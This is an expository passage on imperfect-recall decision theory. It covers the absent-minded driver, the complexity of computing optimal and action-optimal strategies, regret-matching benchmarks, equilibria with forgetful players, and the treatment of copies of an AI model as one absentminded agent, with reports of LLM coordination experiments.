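The problem is also hard without absentmindedness. Another of the 2023 proofs starts from a list of conditions, each of which gives a truth value for each of three statements and is satisfied if at least one of the three has its given value. Chance picks a condition, and the agent must then call each of its three statements true or false, without knowing which condition it is or remembering her other answers. She wins if her answers satisfy the condition. She can win every time only if some assignment of truth values satisfies all the conditions, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Since she never passes through the same information set twice, some pure strategy is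 optimal, but with *n* statements there are 2ⁿ pure strategies to search.

If she tosses a coin for every answer, she wins with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight possible sets of answers violates the condition. Doing reliably better is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to approximate her best expected payoff to within any fixed error below 1/8.

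These results allow some error. Gimbert and colleagues showed that deciding exactly whether some strategy is worth at least a given amount is complete for the "existential theory of the reals". This class contains the questions that ask whether there are real numbers satisfying given polynomial equations and inequalities, and a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. For the driver, one such question is whether any *p* between 0 and 1 makes 4*p* − 3*p*² at least 1.3. The class includes all of NP and is probably larger. One difficulty with exact answers is that the best probability may be irrational. Suppose a driver faces three identical exits and gets 1 for leaving at the second or third and nothing otherwise. His expected payoff is *p* − *p*³, so his best *p* is 1/√3, and nobody can write out all its digits for someone else to check.

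Some kinds of forgetting do not make planning harder. Čermák and colleagues study "A-loss recall", in which an agent loses information only by forgetting her own actions. The man who has to repeat his password has A-loss recall, but the man who forgets a message does not. An agent who follows a pure strategy can work out from the plan what she did earlier, so forgetting her actions does not hurt her. One can therefore find her best plan in polynomial time, as if she had perfect recall.

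### Plans that pass the causal test

An earlier section showed that the driver is content with his present action exactly where the planning payoff is flat, or where it rises toward a limit he has already reached. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper extends this to any number of actions and information sets. A strategy is action-optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints. When the variables are action probabilities, these conditions require that all the actions used at an information set have the same payoff slope, and that no unused action has a higher one.

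To check this for the driver, write *c* for the probability of continuing and *e* for the probability of exiting, and treat them as separate variables in

U = 4*ce* + *c*².

The slope is 4*e* + 2*c* for continuing and 4*c* for exiting. At *c* = 2/3 both are 8/3, so the conditions hold.

This makes gradient ascent a natural way to look for action-optimal strategies. The method changes the probabilities slightly in the direction that raises the payoff, recalculates the slopes, and repeats. If a step would take the probabilities outside their permitted range, the "projected" version of the method moves them to the nearest permitted point. For the driver, suppose each step changes *p* by a tenth of the slope 4 − 6*p*. Starting at 0.5, *p* goes to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, approaching 2/3. The method stops only where the KKT conditions hold, but these conditions can also hold at poor strategies.

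An example from the 2023 paper shows that the three standards differ. An agent chooses L, C or R at one information set, which she may visit twice, and X or Y at another. If ℓ, *r* and *x* are the probabilities of L, R and X, her expected payoff is 5ℓ*rx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

| Strategy | Expected payoff | Action-optimal? | Passes the evidential test? | Best plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
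| R and Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with equal odds, and X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent who plans C and X gains nothing by changing one action, because she needs both an L and an R to get the 5, but she would gain by changing her rule for the whole information set. An agent who plans R and Y could do better only by changing her rules at both information sets, which neither test covers.

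Gradient ascent finds an approximately action-optimal strategy in time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the tree and of one over the permitted error. This is efficient for a few decimal places but not for a hundred, because each extra digit makes the permitted error ten times smaller. At such high precision, the problem is CLS-complete. CLS ("continuous local search") contains problems that always have a solution because one can keep making smooth improvements until none is left, though this may take an enormous number of steps. Researchers doubt that CLS-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but these problems are probably easier than NP-hard ones.

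### Plans that pass the evidential test

With a single information set, finding a strategy that passes the evidential test amounts to finding the best plan, so it is just as hard. Tewolde and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time method can find strategies that pass this test in general, even to moderate precision, unless NP = ZPP. If NP = ZPP, randomized methods could solve every problem in NP exactly in polynomial time on average, which few researchers expect.

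*Imperfect-Recall Games* considers the case where the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit. One can then repeatedly replace the rule at one information set with the best reply to the rules at all the others. This takes polynomial time at moderate precision, but at high precision the problem is PLS-complete. PLS is the counterpart of CLS for searches that move in discrete steps, such as rearranging two teams by moving one person at a time.

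| Task | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a plan can reach a given payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a strategy that passes the evidential test | Polynomial time if the number of actions is limited | PLS-complete if the number of actions is limited |
| Find an action-optimal strategy | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

Action-optimality is also easier to verify, because it only requires comparing the available actions at each information set, whereas the evidential test requires maximizing a polynomial.

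Both papers discuss whether this is a reason for agents with limited computing power to reason causally. It is a weak reason, because the causal test is easier partly because more strategies pass it, including the one worth 0 in the example above. Experiments are needed to measure how good the strategies found by fast methods are in practice.

### One step of regret matching

Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compare gradient methods with regret matching, a method that programs for poker and other two-player games have used with great success. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It plays each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

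Suppose the driver starts with a fair coin, so *c* = *e* = 1/2. The slopes are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, and the mixture averages 2.5. Continuing therefore has a regret of +0.5 and exiting −0.5. Only continuing has a positive total regret, so the next rule is to continue for certain.

At that rule, the slopes are 2 for continuing and 4 for exiting, and the mixture scores 2. Exiting therefore adds 2 to its total regret, and continuing adds nothing. The variant called regret matching⁺ resets negative totals to zero after each step, so the totals are now 0.5 for continuing and 2 for exiting. The next rule is to continue with probability 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Two more steps give probabilities of about 0.656 and 0.664, close to 2/3. The first steps overshoot badly, but later steps shrink as the totals grow, and the method doesn't require choosing a step size.

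When the 2026 comparison was first made, there was no proof that this would work for problems with imperfect recall. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues have since published one in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025). According to the later version of the benchmark paper, they showed that a version of regret matching⁺ converges to approximate KKT points, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

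### Results on 61 problems

The benchmark has three families of problems. In the simulation problems, an agent may go through several tests before acting for real, and it cannot tell the tests from the real thing. In the detection problems, an agent searches a network for hidden groups and remembers its hits but not its misses. The third family consists of randomly generated trees. The smallest problem in the benchmark has 86 nodes. The largest detection problem has about 18 million, and the largest random tree has about 23 million.

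Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best strategy if it finishes, with several faster methods that look only for action-optimal strategies. They allowed four hours for most problems and started each of the faster methods from 12 random strategies. They also gave the gradient methods an advantage by reporting only the results from their best settings on each problem.

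| Method | Settings tried | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which no method found a better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1 | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient | 4 | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient) | 27 | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 1 | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching⁺ | 1 | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, the best strategy it had found when time ran out was worth 6.41. Regret matching⁺ found one worth 8.54 in 19 seconds.

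According to the paper, regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than projected gradient methods. The listed times show a smaller advantage where both finished. On the two largest random trees, for example, projected gradient took 2 hours 33 minutes and 3 hours 37 minutes, while regret matching⁺ took 24 and 23 minutes. The gap is wider on some problems that neither finished. On a detection problem with 3.8 million nodes, projected gradient was 0.003 away from satisfying the KKT conditions when time ran out, and plain regret matching was 0.000002 away. AMSGrad converged most often, but only with the best of 27 settings, and it sometimes converged to a worse strategy. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, it finished in 23 minutes with a value of 15.87, while regret matching⁺ took over three hours and reached 16.36.

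None of the fast methods guarantees a good strategy. On a random tree with 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had found a strategy worth 0.72, while regret matching⁺ converged to one worth 0.66. The paper also constructs cases in which regret matching does as badly as possible. In one of them, an agent visits the same information set four times and gets 16 only for taking one action on the first two visits and the other action on the last two. If the agent takes the first action with probability *x*, the expected payoff is 16*x*²(1 − *x*)². The best strategy is *x* = 1/2, which gives 1. But from any other starting point between 0 and 1, regret matching moves to taking one action with certainty, which gives 0. It then stays there, because changing the action on only one of the four visits still gives 0. Gradient ascent finds the best strategy if it starts close enough.

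### When several players forget

In games with more than one player, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Every finite game with perfect recall has one, but a game with imperfect recall may have none in behavioral strategies.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, show this with an absent-minded driver who is fleeing a policeman. He can wait at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera guarantees that she is caught if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 otherwise. If she continues with probability *p* and he waits at the first exit with probability *q*, her expected payoff is

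*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

This curve bends upward in *p*, so her best reply is always a pure strategy. But if she always exits, he will catch her by waiting at the first exit, and if she always continues, he will catch her by waiting at the end. In either case, she then wants to switch.

Lambert and colleagues restore the existence of an equilibrium by considering only deviations at a single decision, as Aumann and colleagues did for the original driver. With frequency beliefs, the driver has no reason to change her strategy if she continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. The policeman has no reason to change his either, because the driver is equally likely to leave at the first exit and to reach the end. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium of this kind. Whether this holds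 with other beliefs is an open question.

This equilibrium relies heavily on the assumption that the driver controls only her present action. She is indifferent at the lowest point of her payoff curve, so no other *p* would do worse against this policeman. She escapes 38 percent of the time, whereas always exiting would succeed 55 percent of the time. The rule makes more sense as a precaution, since 38 percent is also the most she can guarantee against a policeman who knows her rule. The policeman can hold her to 50 percent by tossing a fair coin. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when two such figures are equal, and here they are not.

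The same paper shows that the search becomes harder with several players. Deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies, even an approximate one, is complete for a class one level above NP. A typical problem in that class is to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply. Evidential equilibria may also fail to exist, and deciding whether one exists is equally hard. Finding an equilibrium that resists single deviations is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall. These results hold even without chance moves, because an absentminded player can replace them. If she needs to act differently on two visits to the same information set, she will choose between two actions with equal probability, which has the same effect as a fair coin toss.

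### What recall is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures how much a player loses by forgetting. It divides her payoff with perfect recall by her payoff without it, and defines the value of recall for a class of games as the largest such ratio, or the limit the ratios approach if there is no largest. The driver would get 4 if he could count exits and gets 4/3 otherwise, a ratio of 3. The ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17, for the man with the forgotten message, and 1 for the man with the password, whose best plan already earns as much as he would get with perfect recall. In general the ratio has no upper limit. For a driver who gets a payoff only for leaving at one particular exit, it grows with the number of exits before that one, and is about 45 for the seventeenth.

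A single decision maker who plans optimally is never worse off for remembering more, because she can ignore what she remembers. But Berker and colleagues show that in two-player games, giving one player perfect recall can reduce both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were. This could happen, for example, if a partner trusts a forgetful player because she cannot tell when cheating would benefit her, and stops trusting her once she can. The games Berker and colleagues construct have essentially only one equilibrium that resists single deviations, so the loss does not come from the players settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one was available.

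## Copies of one AI model as a single agent with imperfect recall

Software is easy to copy, so one AI model often runs in many places at once. Suppose two runs use the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) and receive the same input. Both runs have exactly the same information, so neither can determine which of the two it is. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that in game theory this situation corresponds to several decision points in one information set. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) suggest that it can be useful to treat all the runs of a model as a single agent. This resembles Isbell's organization of many agents with one set of instructions, where the weights are the instructions.

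### Why copies that act at the same time count as absentminded

The driver reaches his exits one at a time, whereas copies may act simultaneously. A game tree shows only one move at a time, so game theorists write simultaneous moves in sequence and hide the first move from whoever makes the second. With two copies, the tree starts with one copy's choice, and each branch leads to a choice by the other. If both copies have the same input, all these decision points belong to the same information set. Every path through the tree passes through that set twice, so the single agent they form is absentminded, even though neither copy has forgotten anything.

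With a thousand runs on the same input, the agent reaches the same information set a thousand times in every course of events. If the inputs differ, the runs are in different information sets. The agent still has imperfect recall, because one run has no access to another's input, but it isn't absentminded. By Isbell's result, it therefore has a best plan without randomization.

Copies can have simpler beliefs than the driver. If both copies always act, every course of events contains two visits, so frequency beliefs and path beliefs both give each copy an even chance of being the one written first. The two rules disagree only if the number of copies is uncertain. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an AI system that half of all households install on one device and the other half on two. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again. A copy should assign probability 1/3 to being alone in its household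 with frequency beliefs, and 1/2 with path beliefs.

### Two copies and two jobs

Suppose two copies of a model must each pick job A or job B. They have the same input and cannot communicate. The team earns 1 if they pick different jobs and 0 if they pick the same one. If their shared rule picks A with probability *p*, the first copy picks A and the second B with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely. The expected payoff is therefore

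2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/2.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | 0 |
| One random draw that both copies use | 0 |
| Independent draws with probability *p* | 2*p*(1 − *p*), at most 1/2 |
| A visible label for each copy | 1 |

A label puts the copies in two separate information sets, so the rule can give job A to copy 1 and job B to copy 2.

If ten copies without labels choose among ten jobs, a deterministic rule sends them all to the same job. If each copy instead picks a job at random with equal odds, the chance that nobody picks a given job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the copies cover about 65 percent of the jobs on average. No other rule that all ten copies follow independently has a higher average. But the copies will cover all ten jobs only about once in 2,800 attempts. Independent randomizing is a reasonable substitute for labels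 if each job is useful on its own, but a very poor one if the team needs every job done.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example with two self-driving taxis. One group needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. Without labels to tell them apart, the taxis must follow the same rule, and the best one is to toss a fair coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. In another version, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if they serve the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing a fair coin is now the worst shared rule, with an expected payoff of 0.5, while always serving the group going home earns 1.

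A deterministic rule may be better than a randomized one even when the copies could score more by acting differently from one another. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that score 1 if they all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chooses *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only about 39 percent of the time. Without labels to tell them apart, the robots should therefore all choose *a*.

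### When the analysis carries over

The job example assumes that the copies have the same input, draw independently, share one payoff, and have no labels or messages. Real deployments often violate at least one of these conditions.

Copies with the same weights may behave differently if their inputs differ, because a single rule can use the difference much as it would use a coin flip or a label. Suppose each copy reads a clock at an unrelated moment and picks A on even seconds and B on odd ones. The copies will then split the jobs about half the time, even if the model is deterministic. If the designer gives one copy an even serial number and the other an odd one, the same kind of rule splits the jobs every time.

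Whether copies sample independently depends on how the model runs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks one. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, which amounts to a pure strategy, so two copies with the same input pick the same job. At higher temperatures, the copies can still share their randomness, because programs usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two otherwise identical runs with the same seed get the same draws, so they pick the same job, even if nobody can predict which one. This is a mixed strategy, like the driver's single coin toss in the bar. Sharing a seed is harmful in the job example but useful when the copies need to match, as in the version where both taxis must go to the same place.

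The copies may also have different payoffs, for example if they act for different users. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a model that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the shared rule cooperates with probability *c*, each copy's expected payoff is 1 + 2*c*, so a designer who wants the copies to do well on average should make them always cooperate. But a copy that cares only about its own payoff and holds the other's behavior fixed always gains 1 by defecting. The best shared rule therefore gives each copy a reason to deviate, unlike the driver's best plan, which gives him no reason to change his present action. The result that planning-optimal rules are action-optimal thus depends on the common payoff.

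Messages can help even if the copies start out identical, provided they can generate random numbers independently. Suppose each copy sends the other a random number from 1 to 100, and the one with the higher number takes job A. They tie only 1 percent of the time. If they toss coins after a tie, their expected payoff is 0.995. Repeated attempts can also help. Two copies that toss coins until they split the jobs will need two rounds on average, and if they remember who took which job, they can keep that arrangement from then on.

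### What one run controls and what training controls

One run's choice of job A doesn't affect which job the other run picks. This fits Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumption that the driver at one exit cannot determine what he does at the other. But the same weights produce both outputs, so changing the weights changes how both runs behave.

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction using influence diagrams. In an influence diagram, points represent chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows show what affects what and what each decision maker knows. Fox and colleagues add a point for the rule behind each decision. In their diagram of the absent-minded driver, a single rule has arrows to both exits, and each arrow represents an independent draw from that rule. Representing a mixed strategy requires an extra decision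 at the outset, with arrows to both exits.

The added points also distinguish absentmindedness from other kinds of forgetting. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it later, after forgetting what it was. In another, he chooses whether to turn over a coin, then forgets whether he has already had his turn and decides again. The ordinary influence diagrams for the two examples are identical, but adding the rules shows that Bob has two separate rules in the first example and one shared rule in the second.

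For two runs of a model, the weights correspond to the shared rule and the outputs to the two decisions. Training changes the rule, while a run's deliberation determines only its own output. Suppose the rule currently picks job A 30 percent of the time. A run that takes the other's behavior as given should pick A, because it will then succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if it picks B. The team's expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.7 if only this run reasons that way, but falls to zero if both runs do, because they both pick A.

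Training by gradient ascent on the team's payoff avoids this. The slope, 2 − 4*p*, is positive at *p* = 0.3, so training also makes A more likely. But it raises *p* for both runs at once in small steps, so *p* approaches 1/2, where the slope is zero, instead of jumping to 1.

Aumann and colleagues' account therefore describes what a single run can bring about, and the planning calculation describes what training can bring about. If a run knows that the shared rule is to pick each job half the time, it gains nothing by departing from that rule. But a run that doesn't know the rule must guess what the other run will do before it can reason causally about its own choice. If it reasons evidentially and expects the other run to reach the same conclusion, it will decide to randomize with equal odds. It must then carry out that decision, using either the model's own sampling or an outside source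 of random numbers. Its expectation may also be wrong, because two runs that sample independently can reach different conclusions in their reasoning.

Piccione and Rubinstein's other assumption is that a new rule governs the present exit and any later one, but not an earlier one. This doesn't fit simultaneous runs, because one comes later than the other only in the way the tree is drawn.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general result about teams whose members share a payoff and follow the same rule. If no small change to the rule would raise the payoff, then no member can raise it by changing only its own behavior, however large the change. Their proof resembles the argument that the driver's best plan is action-optimal. If one member could gain by switching to some action, the team would gain by having every member shift a very small amount of probability to that action. Emmons and colleagues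 describe Piccione and Rubinstein's result as perhaps the closest earlier work.

Once a developer has trained a shared rule to the point where small changes no longer improve it, retraining a single copy therefore cannot improve the payoff either. In the job example, if one copy picks A 60 percent of the time while the other still tosses a fair coin, the payoff stays at 0.5. If the other copy also changes, to picking A 40 percent of the time, the payoff rises to 0.52. Further changes in the same direction lead to one copy always picking A and the other always picking B, for a payoff of 1.

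This also means that the coin-tossing arrangement is unstable if the copies can differ. Once one copy leans slightly toward A, the other does best by always picking B. Emmons and colleagues show that this kind of instability is typical when the best shared rule involves randomizing. In games with two to five players and randomly generated payoffs, the best shared rule they could find was unstable in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the size of the game. In the job example, the instability helps the team. It could hurt the team if users modified their own copies without knowing how others had modified theirs, since two copies that both lean toward A do worse than two that toss fair coins.

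The result does not guarantee that a trained model will cooperate with its copies when their interests differ. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, the philosophical literature on decision theory offers little guidance on how to build a model that does. They cite work in which some learning methods produce behavior closer to causal reasoning and others to evidential reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, causal reasoning leads to defecting and evidential reasoning to cooperating.

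### An older result about rules without memory

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, encountered a similar problem in the 1990s. Their agents often saw only part of the situation and chose each action from the current observation, without remembering earlier ones. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) extended the search for good rules to include those that randomize between actions. In a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, they described a practical method for learning such rules.

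A robot in a row of three rooms illustrates why randomizing can help. The charger is in the middle room, and the two side rooms look the same. The robot starts in one of the side rooms but can't tell which. If it always goes left, it reaches the charger from the right-hand room, but from the left-hand room it keeps running into the wall. If it tosses a fair coin before each move, it reaches the charger from either room in two moves on average. Each time the robot hits the wall, it returns to the same information set without remembering its earlier attempts, so it is absentminded like the driver.

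A language model can do better if it keeps a record of earlier attempts, because it can then tell the attempts apart. It again has reason to randomize when each run starts without that record and receives the same input.

### Where researchers expect to use this

Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a company that installs a recommendation system on many people's phones and wants to learn over the next day which content people like. The phones are not in constant contact with the company. If every phone followed the same deterministic rule, all users would see the same content and the company would learn little, so each phone should choose at random. This argument applies most directly if the phones have identical inputs. If each phone has a serial number, the company can use the numbers to divide the content among the phones more evenly than independent random choices would.

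Other applications involve deliberate forgetting. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) describe a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People may be unwilling to reveal their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it has learned about anyone it rejects. Tewolde and colleagues also cite work on inventors who need to describe an idea to potential funders but risk having it stolen. An inventor could instead describe it to an AI system that makes the funding decision and forgets the idea. In these cases, the system has imperfect recall but need not be absentminded.

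Researchers also apply the theory to agents tested in simulation, where the agent may have to act without knowing whether it is in a test or whether it has been tested before.

### Experiments with language models

Several recent experiments have tested whether copies of a language model can coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two agents running the same model collect eight targets within ten steps. The agents chose at the same time and could not communicate. Some targets required exactly one agent to choose them, and others required both agents to choose them in the same step.

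The agents never completed the task when they had to split the targets with identical instructions at temperature zero. They chose the same target, failed, revised their choices in the same way and failed again. Raising the temperature sometimes led them to choose different targets, but it also made them worse at choosing the same target when they needed to. Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents drawing independently from one distribution over eight targets choose different ones with probability at most 7/8. The chance of collecting all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 27 percent.

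Giving one agent the label "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not solve the problem, and at temperature zero the agents still never finished. In the main experiments, the agents had these labels and ran at a temperature of 0.7. Their success depended heavily on how the instructions told them to reason:

| Instructions | Success when agents must split | Success when agents must match |
|---|---|---|
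| Reason about the scene, then act | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predict the other agent's choice first | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Work out a division of labor from the task and the label | 99.3% | 100% |

So a label that would let two copies split the jobs every time is of little use unless their shared rule uses it. The last row is Yuan and colleagues' own method, which they tested on a benchmark they designed. Their main results come from a single model. They also cite a 2026 study by Hayler and others in which agents did not settle on a convention even after being told their partner was an identical copy.

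Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models on one-round games. They told each instance that its counterpart was running the same model and asked it to state a probability for every action. This lets them measure how well a model chooses its probabilities separately from how well it follows them. Scores run from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the payoff in the worst equilibrium where both players use the same strategy.

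Many models did well when the players needed to match, but several models with publicly available weights scored below −0.5 when the players needed to differ. In the simplest game where they needed to differ, which has two actions, an instance and its copy could have scored 0 by both assigning equal probability to each action. With these models, the instance and its copy tended to put most of the probability on the same action.

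Two commercial models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on the type where the players needed to choose different actions. If every mismatch earns the same score, two copies that state the same odds cannot average more than 0, however many actions there are. GPT-5.6 Luna's instances therefore probably had some way to tell their roles apart. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also describe querying the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2. If the instances could see those labels, they could have used them to coordinate.

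*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests coordination by having one instance write a message that an isolated instance has to interpret. Two instances of the same model did better than instances of two different models, which succeeded 53 to 83 percent of the time on a shared set of 30 word pairs. The same-model rate on that set was 100 percent by construction, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage. The task also gives the instances different roles from the start, which removes the difficulty that the copies in the job example face.

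None of these experiments tests the driver's problem itself. Such a test would be easy to set up, because a model with no record of earlier runs is absentminded by design, whereas experimenters have to distract human subjects or hide the exits from them. One could run the model with a description of the problem and, if it chose to continue, run it again with identical input. The share of runs in which it continued would give its continuation probability, which one could compare with the plan it stated beforehand. The payoffs and the story would have to be new, since the model might otherwise repeat a published answer.
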